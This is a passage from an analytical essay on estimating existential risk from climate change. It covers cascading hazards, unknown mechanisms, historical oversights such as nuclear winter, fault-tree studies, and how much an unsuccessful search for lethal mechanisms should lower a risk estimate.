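Even if the result is right, billions of people would probably still be alive in 2100. The simulation also follows only one pathway, from warming to harvests to hunger, so it doesn't test whether other hazards could complete a catastrophe that one began. Testing that would require estimating how the survivors would cope with a war or a new disease.

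### Replies to the objection

Analysts can estimate indirect effects too. Halstead did, and his best guess for the indirect existential risk was about 1 in 100,000. In the discussion after the talk, he told Futerman that much of his report was already about cascades, such as climate change leading to civil conflict and then to war between states, and asked which pathways he had missed. Futerman answered that those chains were too simple and too clearly defined.

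Halstead's question is a fair one, but it has a fairly specific answer, because climate change can affect the risk from nuclear war in two ways. Let w be the probability of a nuclear war, and k the probability that such a war leads to existential catastrophe. If climate change raises them from w<sub>0</sub> and k<sub>0</sub> to w<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>1</sub>, its contribution through nuclear war is

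**w<sub>1</sub>k<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>0</sub>k<sub>0</sub> = (w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>0</sub>)k<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>0</sub>(k<sub>1</sub> − k<sub>0</sub>)**

The first term is the risk from additional wars. The second is the extra danger in wars that would have happened anyway, because survivors would face a hotter world with less spare food. Suppose climate change raises the chance of war from 10 to 11 per cent, and raises the chance that survivors never recover from a war from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The additional wars add 2 in 100,000 to the risk, and the extra danger in the other wars adds 10 in 100,000. An analyst who asked only whether climate change causes wars would count at most a sixth of the added risk.

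These numbers are invented, and the true second term could be tiny. But the calculation shows that the reply is right in principle. Estimating indirect effects answers the objection for the interactions an analyst has included, if the estimate covers vulnerability as well as the chance of war.

Economic models are less reassuring. According to Halstead's report, models that add up the damage in each sector suggest that 4°C of warming would be equivalent to losing about 5 per cent of what world GDP would be without climate change. One recent model he describes covers flooding, farming, undernourishment, deaths from heat and several effects on work and energy. The list doesn't include war, mass migration or financial crises, so adding up the sectors leaves much the same gap as adding up the hazards.

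The 5 per cent figure is still relevant, because small direct damage is less likely to start a cascade. How much less likely depends on how far failures spread. Futerman points out that when a ship blocked the Suez Canal, the ripple effects seemed far larger than the initial effect.

Halstead also argued that the objection proves too much, because other problems have indirect effects as well. In his view, badly priced water, antimicrobial resistance and housing regulation do economic damage on a similar scale to climate change. He argued that if cascades from climate change add between 0.01 and 1 percentage points to existential risk, problems like these should add about as much, and the total would make doom almost certain. He also asked why bad weather had not set off a global cascade in the 1920s, when people were poorer and less able to adapt.

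The first part of this argument relies on contributions adding up to the total, which they need not do. In the table above, two hazards each contribute 1 in 1,000 to a total of 1 in 1,000. The historical part is better, because a world that collapsed easily would probably have collapsed by now. Futerman replied that the economy has become this interconnected only recently, and that a 5 per cent chance of a cascade per century would probably not have produced one yet. So history is good evidence against extreme fragility, but it can't show that the risk is as low as 1 in 100,000.

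Halstead noted that AI and engineered pandemics could cause cascades too. If every hazard has indirect effects, those effects may not change how the hazards rank as priorities. This is a reasonable point about where to spend money, but it doesn't show that the risk from any hazard is low.

Another reply, which Futerman says Ord makes in *The Precipice*, is that a single risk is more likely than two or more at once because a joint catastrophe needs more to go wrong. One disaster is more likely to happen than two, but the relevant comparison is between the chance that one is fatal alone and the chance that two are fatal together. Suppose the harvest failure, which has a 1 per cent probability, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation for good by itself. That pathway has a probability of 1 in a million. The joint pathway is a hundred times as likely if the disasters are independent, and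 a thousand times as likely if hunger makes war ten times as likely. Ord's argument is therefore stronger for hazards that are often fatal alone than for those that almost never are.

Examining each mechanism can show that an individual scenario is very unlikely. Kemp's scenario requires so many events to happen in order that its probability must be extremely low. Futerman accepts this about scenarios in general, and says that a good one should have a probability of zero, like a single point on a distribution. Kemp's scenario is meant to represent a large class of similar sequences, and the risk depends on the probability of the whole class, which nobody has estimated.

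The last reply is that citing "complexity" without stating a pathway doesn't produce an estimate of the risk. Ord, commenting on the talk, agreed that both approaches have value. He prefers to start with a simple model and add complexity only when it fixes a clear fault, and he is happy to wait for those who favour complex models to produce important results. One commenter pointed out that New Zealand grows plenty of food but moves it by road and has closed its only oil refinery. This result came from studying vulnerability and is useful to the country's government, but it doesn't show how likely humanity is to go extinct.

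This reply succeeds against anyone who argues that the risk is high because the world is complex. It has much less force against someone who uses complexity only to question a very low estimate, as Futerman mostly does. He says that climate change is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that Halstead has not given compelling evidence that the probability is exceptionally small.

Complexity should raise the risk estimate more for some hazards than for others. Futerman credits the researcher Anders Sandberg with picturing risks as a network that has a densely connected core and a periphery where hazards have few links to one another. A particle collider that could destroy the planet would be far out on the periphery, since the result would be the same whether harvests were good or bad. Climate change is near the core, because it affects food, migration and politics at once. An analyst who considers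 each hazard alone therefore misses little of the risk from the collider but could miss most of the risk from climate change.

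## Mechanisms missing from the list

The pandemic and the poor harvests in Futerman's scenario are both familiar dangers, but researchers may overlook the combination. The rest of P(U), the residual probability, comes from mechanisms that nobody has described. For example, even a careful 1970 list of the ways a nuclear war could kill people would probably have omitted smoke blocking out the sun.

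A reader could not have told from that list that anything was missing, because a list of five pathways doesn't show whether there are others. Kaplan and Garrick include a row for "other" scenarios, which makes any list complete by definition, but an analyst still has to give that row a probability.

### The catch-all and unconceived alternatives

Philosophers of science have the same difficulty with theories. On the Bayesian view of science, a scientist holds a credence in each rival theory and revises it as evidence comes in. The credences have to add up to 1, but scientists have never thought of every possible theory. So they also need a credence in what the philosopher Abner Shimony called the *catch-all hypothesis*, that none of the stated theories is true.

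With two stated theories, T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub>, and a catch-all C, the credence in T<sub>1</sub> after seeing evidence E is

**P(T<sub>1</sub> given E) = P(E given T<sub>1</sub>)P(T<sub>1</sub>) / [P(E given T<sub>1</sub>)P(T<sub>1</sub>) + P(E given T<sub>2</sub>)P(T<sub>2</sub>) + P(E given C)P(C)]**

Scientists can work out what to expect if a stated theory is true, but the last term is hard to estimate because it depends on what to expect if the truth is "something else". Another philosopher, Wesley Salmon, concluded that scientists should settle for comparing the stated theories, because the catch-all cancels out of the ratio of any two theories' probabilities.

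Comparing only the listed mechanisms is enough for some decisions about hazards. If one pathway has a probability of 6 in a million and another 2 in a million, the first is three times as likely whatever the value of P(U), the probability of the catch-all. A government choosing which of the two to guard against can therefore ignore P(U). It can't ignore P(U) when deciding whether the hazard is safe, because the total risk could be 8 in a million or 8 in a thousand, depending on P(U).

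Kyle Stanford, in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, argues that scientists should expect the catch-all to matter. Researchers often choose a theory by rejecting every other explanation they can think of, which is reliable only if they have thought of the true one. Stanford examines nineteenth-century theories of heredity and finds that Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each failed to think of later theories that fitted the evidence of their day about as well as their own. He calls this the *problem of unconceived alternatives*.

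Mechanism-by-mechanism analysis is also a form of elimination, but an analyst who finds no way for a hazard to cause extinction may have missed nothing, because there may be none. Some account of heredity is true, so a scientist whose options leave it out is bound to choose a wrong one. Stanford's history is therefore better evidence that experts misunderstand how hazards work than that some undiscovered process could kill everyone. His critics also reply that far more people look for alternatives now than in Darwin's time.

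### Four things that experts missed

Nuclear winter is the clearest historical case. By the 1970s, experts on nuclear war were studying blast, heat, radioactive fallout and damage to the ozone layer, but not smoke. A 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences also considered dust. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much smoke the fires from a nuclear war would produce and found that it could block much of the sunlight over the Northern Hemisphere for weeks. In 1983 Richard Turco and four colleagues, including Carl Sagan, modelled the resulting cold, 38 years after the first atomic bomb was built. The idea needed no new physics, since whole cities had burned in the Second World War and everyone knew that smoke blocks light.

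The Antarctic ozone hole surprised scientists who were already worried about ozone. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Models based on their work predicted a gradual loss over many decades. But in 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Scientists had identified the right chemical and the right harm, but they badly underestimated the speed because their models included reactions between gases and left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. Clouds form in the Antarctic stratosphere during the very cold winter, and chlorine on their particles turns into forms that destroy ozone quickly once the sun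 returns.

Ord and colleagues give two further examples. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and it exploded with 15. They had counted on one form of lithium, lithium-6, to produce fuel for the explosion, and had treated the lithium-7 in the device as inert. It turned out to react as well. Fallout reached nearby islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one of the crew. The designers learned about the missing reaction from the explosion itself. Blast and fallout had been on everyone's list, so what they had missed was a reason for both to be much larger. (It is also an example of an error in reasoning about a listed pathway.)

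The other example is an estimate of the Earth's age rather than of a hazard. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth had been cooling for 20 to 40 million years. He considered the planet's temperature and how fast rock conducts heat, but he did not know about radioactivity, which physicists discovered in 1896 and soon found to be a source of heat. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times his estimate.

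Kelvin's biggest omission may have been heat transport within the Earth rather than radioactivity. His former assistant John Perry pointed out in 1895 that heat could move through the interior much more easily than Kelvin assumed, and modern geophysicists think this explains most of the error. In a related calculation about the Sun, Kelvin had in effect included a catch-all for heat sources then unknown, but he gave it far too little weight.

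All four cases are included because somebody missed a mechanism, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. A fair sample would also include the many assessments of bridges, drugs and power stations in which nothing important was missing, but few people write about those. The cases do show that capable people with strong reasons to be careful can overlook a large effect for decades. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because none of the missing mechanisms is known to complete a pathway to it.

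Scientists discovered the ozone hole by measuring the damage while it was still limited, and they discovered the mechanism missing from the Castle Bravo predictions only after the bomb exploded. Crutzen and Birks worked out the effect of smoke without having observed it in a nuclear war. If a mechanism would kill everyone the first time it operated, researchers would have to work it out in advance, as Crutzen and Birks did.

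### How people judge "all other causes"

An analyst who includes a row for "other" pathways usually has to fill it in by judgement. In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how well people do this by asking them why cars fail to start. A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. The complete tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

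One group of college students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw versions with three of the named branches removed. Each student divided 100 cases of a car failing to start among the branches they saw. The researchers warned them that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility, so students given a shortened tree should have assigned the missing branches' failures to "other". The researchers repeated the study with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report both sets of results in *Facts vs. Fears*.

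| Group | Number of people | Share given to "other" (per cent) | Share needed to match the full tree (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8 | |
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 29 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 26 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0 | |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 16 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

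The students increased the share they gave to "other" when branches were removed, but by far too little. Those who lost the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have added 39 percentage points to it but added only about 6. They assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share, for instance, rose from 26 to 43 per cent. In a second study, people with shortened trees also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

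Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. When the same branches were missing, the mechanics raised their figure for "other" by about 41 per cent of what they should have, against 16 per cent for the students, though the groups were too small to show much about the difference. Still, the mechanics' figure was only about half what it should have been, even though they repaired the machine for a living.

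In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) found that people underestimated the causes missing from a fault tree mainly because of availability. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the missing branches did not come to mind. Ambiguity made the underestimation worse when it was unclear which branch a cause belonged to. People might also reasonably have assumed that the tree included all the important causes, so Russo and Kolzow varied the cover story to make the tree more or less credible, but credibility explained none of the underestimation.

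The experiment suggests which way people are likely to err when they judge the "other" row, but it gives no estimate of the error's size for existential risks, so analysts should not simply triple their figure for "other". The correct answers in the experiment were the judgements of people who saw the full tree, rather than repair records. More importantly, most drivers already know about flat batteries and faulty ignitions, so the participants were failing to recall causes they knew, whereas nobody in 1970 could have recalled nuclear winter, because nobody had worked it out.

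### Packing and unpacking

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by saying that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so one description of an event can seem more likely than another description of the same event. In one experiment, people estimated an 18 per cent chance that an American's death would be from cancer, 22 per cent from a heart attack and 33 per cent from some other natural cause, for a total of 73 per cent. Another group, asked about "natural causes" as a whole, estimated 58 per cent.

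In the theory, each description A has a degree of support s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is

**P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]**

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, illustrate this with five films competing for the Best Picture Oscar. If each film has a support of 1, each should get a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. But someone asked about one film compares it with "some other film wins", and grouping the other four in a single phrase makes them seem weaker. If this halves their combined support from 4 to 2, the film gets 1/(1 + 2), or 33 per cent. When people are asked about each film in turn, the five probabilities add up to 167 per cent.

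The discount also seems to grow when the evidence for the named options is stronger. Brenner and Koehler describe an experiment in which people separately judged how likely each of five suspects was to have committed a murder. The probabilities had a higher total when the case file gave stronger evidence against every suspect. If this carries over to existential risk, a detailed report on five pathways may lead readers to discount a sixth more heavily, even though it contains no evidence against one.

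Support theory doesn't imply that people always underestimate the total risk. Someone asked only "how likely is it that famine destroys civilisation?" compares one vivid pathway with all other futures packed together, including those in which nothing terrible happens, and will tend to overestimate the probability. So people may overestimate P(L) when they judge the listed pathways one at a time, and underestimate P(U) when they judge the rest together.

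One remedy is to split the "other" row into kinds of mechanism. When search planners consider how a missing person could have left the search area, for example, they think it more likely that the person did. For technical risks, a good starting point is Slovic and colleagues' list of common ways in which experts overlook pathways to disaster. Experts forget about operator error, are slow to notice harm that builds up gradually, and fail to foresee how people will respond to safety measures. A levee makes people feel safe enough to build more houses behind it, so there are fewer floods but each one does more damage.

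Breaking a risk into separate mechanisms can also lead people to overestimate it, because naming a kind of mechanism makes it seem more likely whether or not it exists. Kaufman found this problem with the many "other" categories in his cryonics model.

### Completeness uncertainty

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the term *completeness uncertainty* for uncertainty about contributors to risk that a model leaves out. It separates this from uncertainty about the model's numbers and about its form. Analysts know about some of these omissions, such as earthquakes in a study that covers only equipment failures. They can estimate those risks separately, or show that even a pessimistic estimate would make little difference. Other omissions are unknown, and no further calculation with the model will reveal them.

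Engineers deal with the unknown part mainly through design. They leave generous safety margins and build several barriers, one behind another, so that a later barrier can stop an accident whatever started it. For example, a strong containment building helps keep radioactive material in after a core melts, even if nobody foresaw the cause. Engineers can reduce P(U) this way without knowing its value.

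But the barriers can share a weakness that is also missing from the list. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Slovic and colleagues report that the fire damaged all five of the plant's emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, because the electrical cables controlling its safety systems ran close together. An analyst who had treated the five systems as independent and multiplied their failure probabilities would have underestimated the chance of all five failing together.

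### Ways to estimate the remainder

When a type of disaster has happened many times, analysts can check their list of mechanisms against how often it has occurred. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir first fills. If an engineer's listed mechanisms gave a probability of only 1 in 1,000, the remaining risk, about 1 in 430, would have to come from mechanisms the engineer had missed or misjudged. Analysts can't make this check for human extinction because there are no past cases to compare with.

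Another method uses the rate of late discoveries. For nuclear weapons, one could count nuclear winter and perhaps also damage to the ozone layer, which scientists recognised as a danger in the 1970s. That gives one or two major discoveries in about eighty years. The rate is sensitive to what counts as major and to how hard people were looking. Even a good estimate of how many mechanisms remain undiscovered would supply only half of what we need. If n is the expected number of undiscovered mechanisms, and q is the average probability that one of them causes an existential catastrophe this century, then

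**P(U) ≤ n × q**

If n is 0.5, the limit is 1 in 200 when q is 1 in 100, and 1 in 200,000 when q is 1 in 100,000. The history of late discoveries helps somewhat in estimating n but very little in estimating q, because none of the mechanisms in it has caused an existential catastrophe.

Statisticians have a more elegant method for estimating what they have not yet seen. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the main idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had broken codes during the war. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next observation will be of a new type is

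**number of types seen exactly once / total number of observations**

A garage, for example, might have logged the causes of 100 starting failures. The battery caused 45, the starter motor 25, the ignition 15 and the fuel supply 9. The other six each had a different cause, seen only once, such as a mouse chewing through a wire. The estimated chance that the next car failed for a reason not in the log is therefore 6/100, or about 6 per cent.

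This works because exactly six of the 100 failures in the log, those with one-off causes, would have been new to a mechanic who had seen only the other 99. The next failure should be in roughly the same position as any of these 100, provided that the failures are independent and their causes don't become more or less common over time.

For existential catastrophes the estimate is 0/0, because there are no observations. A researcher could apply it to smaller disasters instead. If four of 40 laboratory accidents are of types seen only once, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the next accident will be of a new type. But the method does not account for how much harm each type does, so it cannot show whether a new type of accident could end civilisation.

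One might also apply the Good–Turing estimate to experts' suggestions. Suppose ten experts name five pathways each, and four of the pathways are mentioned only once. The estimated probability that the *next suggestion* will be new is then 4/50, or 8 per cent. This probability could be close to zero because the list is complete, or because the experts have all read the same papers. A survey of this kind in the 1960s might have found hardly any one-off suggestions and still missed nuclear winter.

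Some people would rather not assign a probability. In *What's the worst case*, the climatologist Judith Curry suggests sorting outcomes by whether anyone has shown them to be possible, drawing on a distinction by the philosopher Gregor Betz. *Verified possibilities* are outcomes that someone has shown to be possible, while *unverified possibilities* are ones that someone has described but nobody has shown to be either possible or impossible. Curry thinks the unverified ones may be the most informative for managing risk. Her scheme is a good way to stop analysts from discarding a frightening scenario just because they can't quantify it. But someone has to describe an outcome before anyone can sort it, so the scheme doesn't help with mechanisms that nobody has imagined.

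### Does the IPCC's range cover unknown unknowns?

Measurements can sometimes capture the effects of mechanisms that nobody has identified. Climate sensitivity is the best example. In its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually cause 3°C of warming, with a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. 80,000 Hours takes the IPCC to have tried to account for unknown unknowns, but critics disagree.

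The case for the range is that the IPCC combined evidence from the physics of known feedbacks, temperatures measured since the nineteenth century, ancient climates, and relationships between what climate models predict and what scientists can observe today. Any feedback at work in an ancient climate affected its temperature, even if no scientist has thought of it. An unknown feedback that had a large effect under similar conditions should therefore have left some trace in the record. Unknown feedbacks can cool the planet as well as warm it.

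Critics point out that the IPCC made a narrower claim. It added uncertainty to some of the separate lines of evidence but made no extra allowance in the combined estimate, because it judged that the lines were unlikely to all be biased in the same direction. An unknown feedback might also depend on how fast the planet warms, or begin only at temperatures outside the range the evidence covers well.

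The IPCC's judgement seems reasonable for climate sensitivity, but it doesn't extend to the risk to civilisation. Ancient climates contain no evidence about how governments or modern farms respond to heat, so we can't use them to check for unknown mechanisms in those responses. Ord similarly writes in *The Precipice* that the only known ways for climate change to directly cause extinction or irrevocable collapse are a runaway greenhouse effect and the related moist greenhouse effect, but that this doesn't rule out unknown ones, since the changes may be unprecedented in size or speed.

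P(U) can be much higher than the probability of any single unlisted mechanism, because it is the probability that at least one of a very large number of them is real and leads to catastrophe. Defenders of the low estimates also argue that a mechanism with no evidence for it is unlikely to exist. This is true of any particular mechanism one might make up, but it does not show that P(U) is low.

### Unknown hazards

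In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the probability of existential catastrophe from unforeseen man-made risks at about 1 in 30 over the next century. His estimate is for hazards that nobody has identified yet, such as technologies that have not been invented. It therefore can't be used for P(U), which covers the undiscovered ways in which a known hazard, such as warming, could destroy us.

Nuclear weapons have been both an unknown hazard and a known hazard with an unknown mechanism. In 1920 nobody had discovered fission. In 1960 governments had thousands of nuclear weapons, but nobody knew how smoke from a nuclear war would affect the climate.

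Someone who added Ord's 1 in 30 to the estimate for each of ten known hazards would count the same danger ten times and raise the total by as much as 1 in 3. They would also mislead anyone deciding what to prevent. Stopping global warming would remove whatever undiscovered mechanisms warming has, but most of the danger from uninvented technologies would remain. The exception is danger that depends on both. If a hotter world made governments more willing to risk using an untested invention, part of the resulting danger would count as risk from warming, even though nobody today could name the invention.

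## What an unsuccessful search for mechanisms shows

Researchers can't assess undiscovered mechanisms one by one, but they can look for them. If many able people have spent years looking for another way that warming could end civilisation and have found nothing, that is some evidence that there isn't one. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on the search's *detection power*, which is the probability that it would have found such a mechanism if one existed.

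### Updating on an empty search

The five listed pathways from the hypothetical hazard H have a combined probability of at most 10 in a million per century. An unlisted mechanism is *lethal* if it could complete a pathway from H to existential catastrophe, which again includes both extinction and unrecoverable collapse. Let p be our credence, before any search, that H has a lethal unlisted mechanism, and let d be the detection power.

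Suppose p is 1 per cent and d is 0.9, and imagine 10,000 hazards about which we know exactly as much as about H. About 100 of them have a lethal unlisted mechanism. Searchers find it in 90 cases and miss it in 10. They also find nothing for the 9,900 hazards that have no such mechanism, so 9,910 searches are empty in total. After an empty search, the probability that H has a lethal unlisted mechanism is therefore 10/9,910, or about 0.1 per cent.

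The same reasoning with letters gives

**P(mechanism exists given nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)**

The numerator is the probability that a mechanism exists and the searchers miss it. The denominator is the total probability that they find nothing, assuming they never mistake a harmless process for a lethal one. Finding nothing therefore multiplies the odds that a mechanism exists by 1 − d.

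A mechanism can exist without operating. For example, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight only if cities burn. The residual probability, P(U), therefore also depends on the chance that something triggers the mechanism. The table uses a 1 per cent chance of a trigger this century.

| Detection power | Probability that a lethal unlisted mechanism exists | P(U) if the trigger probability is 1 per cent |
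|---|---|---|
| 0 (no search) | 1 per cent | 100 in a million |
| 0.3 | 0.7 per cent | 70 in a million |
| 0.9 | 0.1 per cent | 10 in a million |
| 0.99 | 0.01 per cent | 1 in a million |

Even with a detection power of 0.9, the residual is 1 in 100,000. This equals the total for the five listed pathways, so an analyst who reported only that total would leave out about half the risk. With a detection power of 0.3, the listed pathways would account for an eighth of the risk.

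The search can't determine p or the trigger probability, so both must be assumed. If p were 10 per cent, the residual risk after a search with a detection power of 0.9 would be about 110 in a million. If p kept its original value but the trigger probability were 1 in 10,000, the residual risk would be 0.1 in a million, which the analyst could safely ignore. People also tend to notice mechanisms that operate easily, so any still undiscovered after a long search are probably harder to trigger than average.

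### What determines detection power

People searching for mechanisms are most likely to find them in systems they understand well. An engineer who knows every part of a pump can be fairly sure they have considered the ways it can jam. Nobody has a comparable description of how governments, farms and banks would behave in a much hotter world. But understanding the parts isn't enough, since experts missed nuclear winter for decades even though they already knew the necessary physics.

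Detection power can also vary within a single hazard. Thousands of scientists study the physical effects of 2 or 3°C of warming, so if one of those effects could by itself kill everyone, somebody would probably have noticed. Halstead found that nobody had studied the extreme warming that could follow a breakup of low clouds, so the absence of a known lethal mechanism there is weak evidence that none exists. An analyst who gives one detection power for "climate change" is averaging over levels of warming, and it may be 0.99 for some and 0.1 for others.

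Adding searchers helps only to the extent that they would miss different things. If two teams each have a detection power of 0.9 and their errors are independent, their combined detection power is 0.99. But suppose that any competent team has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of four-fifths of the possible mechanisms, and no chance of finding the rest, which depend on science that nobody knows yet. One team then has a detection power of 0.72. If ten such teams were independent, they would all miss a mechanism about three times in a million, but they actually miss one at least 20 per cent of the time. If p is 1 per cent, the first unsuccessful search lowers it to 0.28 per cent, and the next nine together lower it only to 0.20 per cent. Adding an ecologist or a historian of famine might therefore help more than adding another ten climate modellers.

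How much an unsuccessful search shows also depends on the searcher's incentives. A young scientist who discovers a new way for warming to end civilisation will probably become famous, and so has a good reason to look. A company assessing its own product has the opposite incentive, and may stop looking early or keep quiet about what it finds. Madsen and Yousefi, who model the inferences people draw from silence, suggest that silence often reflects a conflict in the silent person's motives. A report that lists no serious dangers may likewise reflect the conflicting motives of whoever wrote it.

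The public also learns nothing from a search if the searchers don't publish. If they have a 90 per cent chance of finding a mechanism if one exists, but would announce it only half the time, a reader who has heard of no mechanism should use a detection power of 0.45. Searchers may withhold a finding because it is commercially awkward or dangerous to publish.

Finally, a search is more likely to find a mechanism that first does visible damage on a small scale, as ozone loss did. It is less likely to find one that has almost no effect below some threshold. This is a problem for assessing existential risk, because people would also have little time to stop such a mechanism.

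Software engineers sometimes measure detection power directly by planting known bugs in a program and counting how many the testers find. The nearest equivalent for a hazard is to ask whether the analyst's methods would have found the mechanisms we now know about, using only what people knew before their discovery. A 1970 review of the literature on nuclear war would probably have failed this test by leaving out smoke. One case proves little, but it is a reason to doubt that a literature review can have a detection power of 0.99 for mechanisms outside the literature.

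### From "I see none" to "there is none"

In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elliott Sober examined the common slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, using fossils as one of his examples. Suppose that intermediate forms must once have lived if two species share an ancestor, but that there is only a 10 per cent chance that any lived if the species had separate origins. Suppose also that if intermediates did live, palaeontologists have a 1 per cent chance of finding a fossil of one. Finding an intermediate fossil is then ten times as likely if the species share an ancestor. Finding none is more likely if they don't, but only by a factor of 0.999/0.990, or about 1.01.

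So the slogan is strictly false, but in a case like this it is nearly true. The LessWrong post *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* illustrates this with confessions. If guilty suspects hardly ever confess, the lack of a confession is almost no evidence of innocence, even though a confession would be strong evidence of guilt. As the chance that a guilty suspect will confess approaches zero, so does the effect of not getting a confession. In the same way, years of searching for lethal mechanisms without finding one may change people's minds very little, even though a convincing new mechanism can change them quickly.

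Philosophers of religion have argued about this inference for decades. William Rowe described a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for days before dying. We can see no good purpose that would justify God in allowing this, and Rowe concluded that there probably is none. Critics call this a "noseeum" inference, a name that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* traces to Midwestern bugs so small that campers never find them in their tents. *Skeptical Theism* suggests reading the inference as an induction from a sample, which concludes that nothing justifies the suffering because no reason examined so far does. The inference about hazards has the same form, with pathways in place of reasons.

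Stephen Wykstra replied that a person may infer "there is none" from "I see none" only if they would probably see one if it were there. Wykstra and Perrine (2012), in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, illustrate this with a doctor who drops a hypodermic needle on the floor, picks it up, examines it closely, sees no viruses and uses it. Viruses are invisible to the naked eye, so the needle would look the same with or without them, however carefully the doctor examined it.

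Their condition applies only to strong evidence, which they define as evidence that properly moves someone from suspending judgement, at a probability of around 0.5, to belief, at around 0.99. In the notation used here, an empty search is strong evidence only if the detection power, d, is about 0.99. "Probably would have seen it" is therefore a minimum, and a search can meet it and still leave a lot of doubt. For example, a detection power of 0.6 only cuts the odds of a mechanism to 40 per cent of what they were.

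Justin McBrayer objected that the condition rules out too much ordinary evidence. Someone who leaves ice cubes in the sun on a hot day and goes indoors has every reason to think the ice has melted, even though they would have the same evidence if it somehow hadn't. Wykstra and Perrine respond by reading the condition as a conditional probability. The ice then seems to pass, because in most cases where ice is still frozen, nobody has left it in the hot sun. So the condition still allows people to reach conclusions about things they can't see, if their general knowledge covers the case. An analyst can likewise have strong grounds for thinking a hazard is safe that don't come from a search. But an analyst whose only ground is that a search found nothing risks making the doctor's mistake.

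### The no-alternatives argument

Physicists have put a lot of trust in string theory, which nobody can test with present equipment, partly because they have found no good alternative to it. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) argue that failing to find an alternative can be a legitimate reason to trust a theory. They reason that a hard search for rival theories is more likely to fail if few rivals exist, and that if few exist, the theory scientists already have is more likely to fit future observations.

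"The No Alternatives Argument" proves that a failed search for alternatives to a theory must raise the theory's probability at least slightly, given some fairly weak assumptions. One is that scientists aren't certain that there are infinitely many alternatives. Another is that the failure bears on the theory only through what it reveals about the number of alternatives. The argument has some precedent in the Higgs mechanism, which physicists trusted from the 1980s because nothing else seemed to fit the data, and confirmed in 2012 when they found the Higgs particle.

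If we replace alternatives to the theory with unlisted lethal mechanisms, and the theory's success with the hazard's safety, the proof supports the modest claim that finding no such mechanism should lower our estimate of the danger. The criticisms are useful mainly because only some of them apply to hazards.

van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, asks why the probability of a theory should depend on how many rivals it has. He thinks anyone who insists that only observations can support a theory will reject that step, so the proof can't persuade them. He also gives an example with ten rival hypotheses in which eliminating one makes four others less likely, because it undermines a background assumption they share. The example doesn't seem to work. The assumption becomes less likely only because the first hypothesis is gone, so updating on both counts the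 same evidence twice. His final probabilities also add up to slightly more than 1. His main objection is better, but it doesn't apply to hazards. Even if it is unclear why the number of rivals should matter to a theory, the number of lethal mechanisms clearly matters to safety, because a hazard with none can't kill us.

Dawid and colleagues themselves raise a more serious problem. When scientists find no alternative, it may be because there isn't one or because the problem is too hard for them, and the failure may support the second explanation more than the first. For hazards, the size of this effect depends on how likely we thought a mechanism was before the search. Suppose we think the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a detection power of 0.9, or hard, with a detection power of 0.1. If we gave a mechanism a 50 per cent chance of existing, an empty search should raise our credence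 that the problem is hard from 50 to 63 per cent. If we gave it only a 1 per cent chance, our credence should hardly move, because we expected to find nothing in either case. An analyst who starts with a low p therefore learns little from the failure about how good the search was, and has to judge that from other evidence.

The original proof also assumed that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives. Herzberg (2014) proves the result without this assumption in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*. For hazards, though, the dependence can change the numbers a lot, because complicated systems probably have more undiscovered mechanisms and are harder to search. Suppose H is equally likely to be simple, with p at 0.1 per cent and d at 0.9, or complicated, with p at 1.9 per cent and d at 0.1. Using the averages, 1 per cent and 0.5, the formula gives 0.5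 per cent after an empty search. The correct answer is nearly 0.9 per cent, because almost all the danger is in the complicated case, where the search would probably miss a mechanism.

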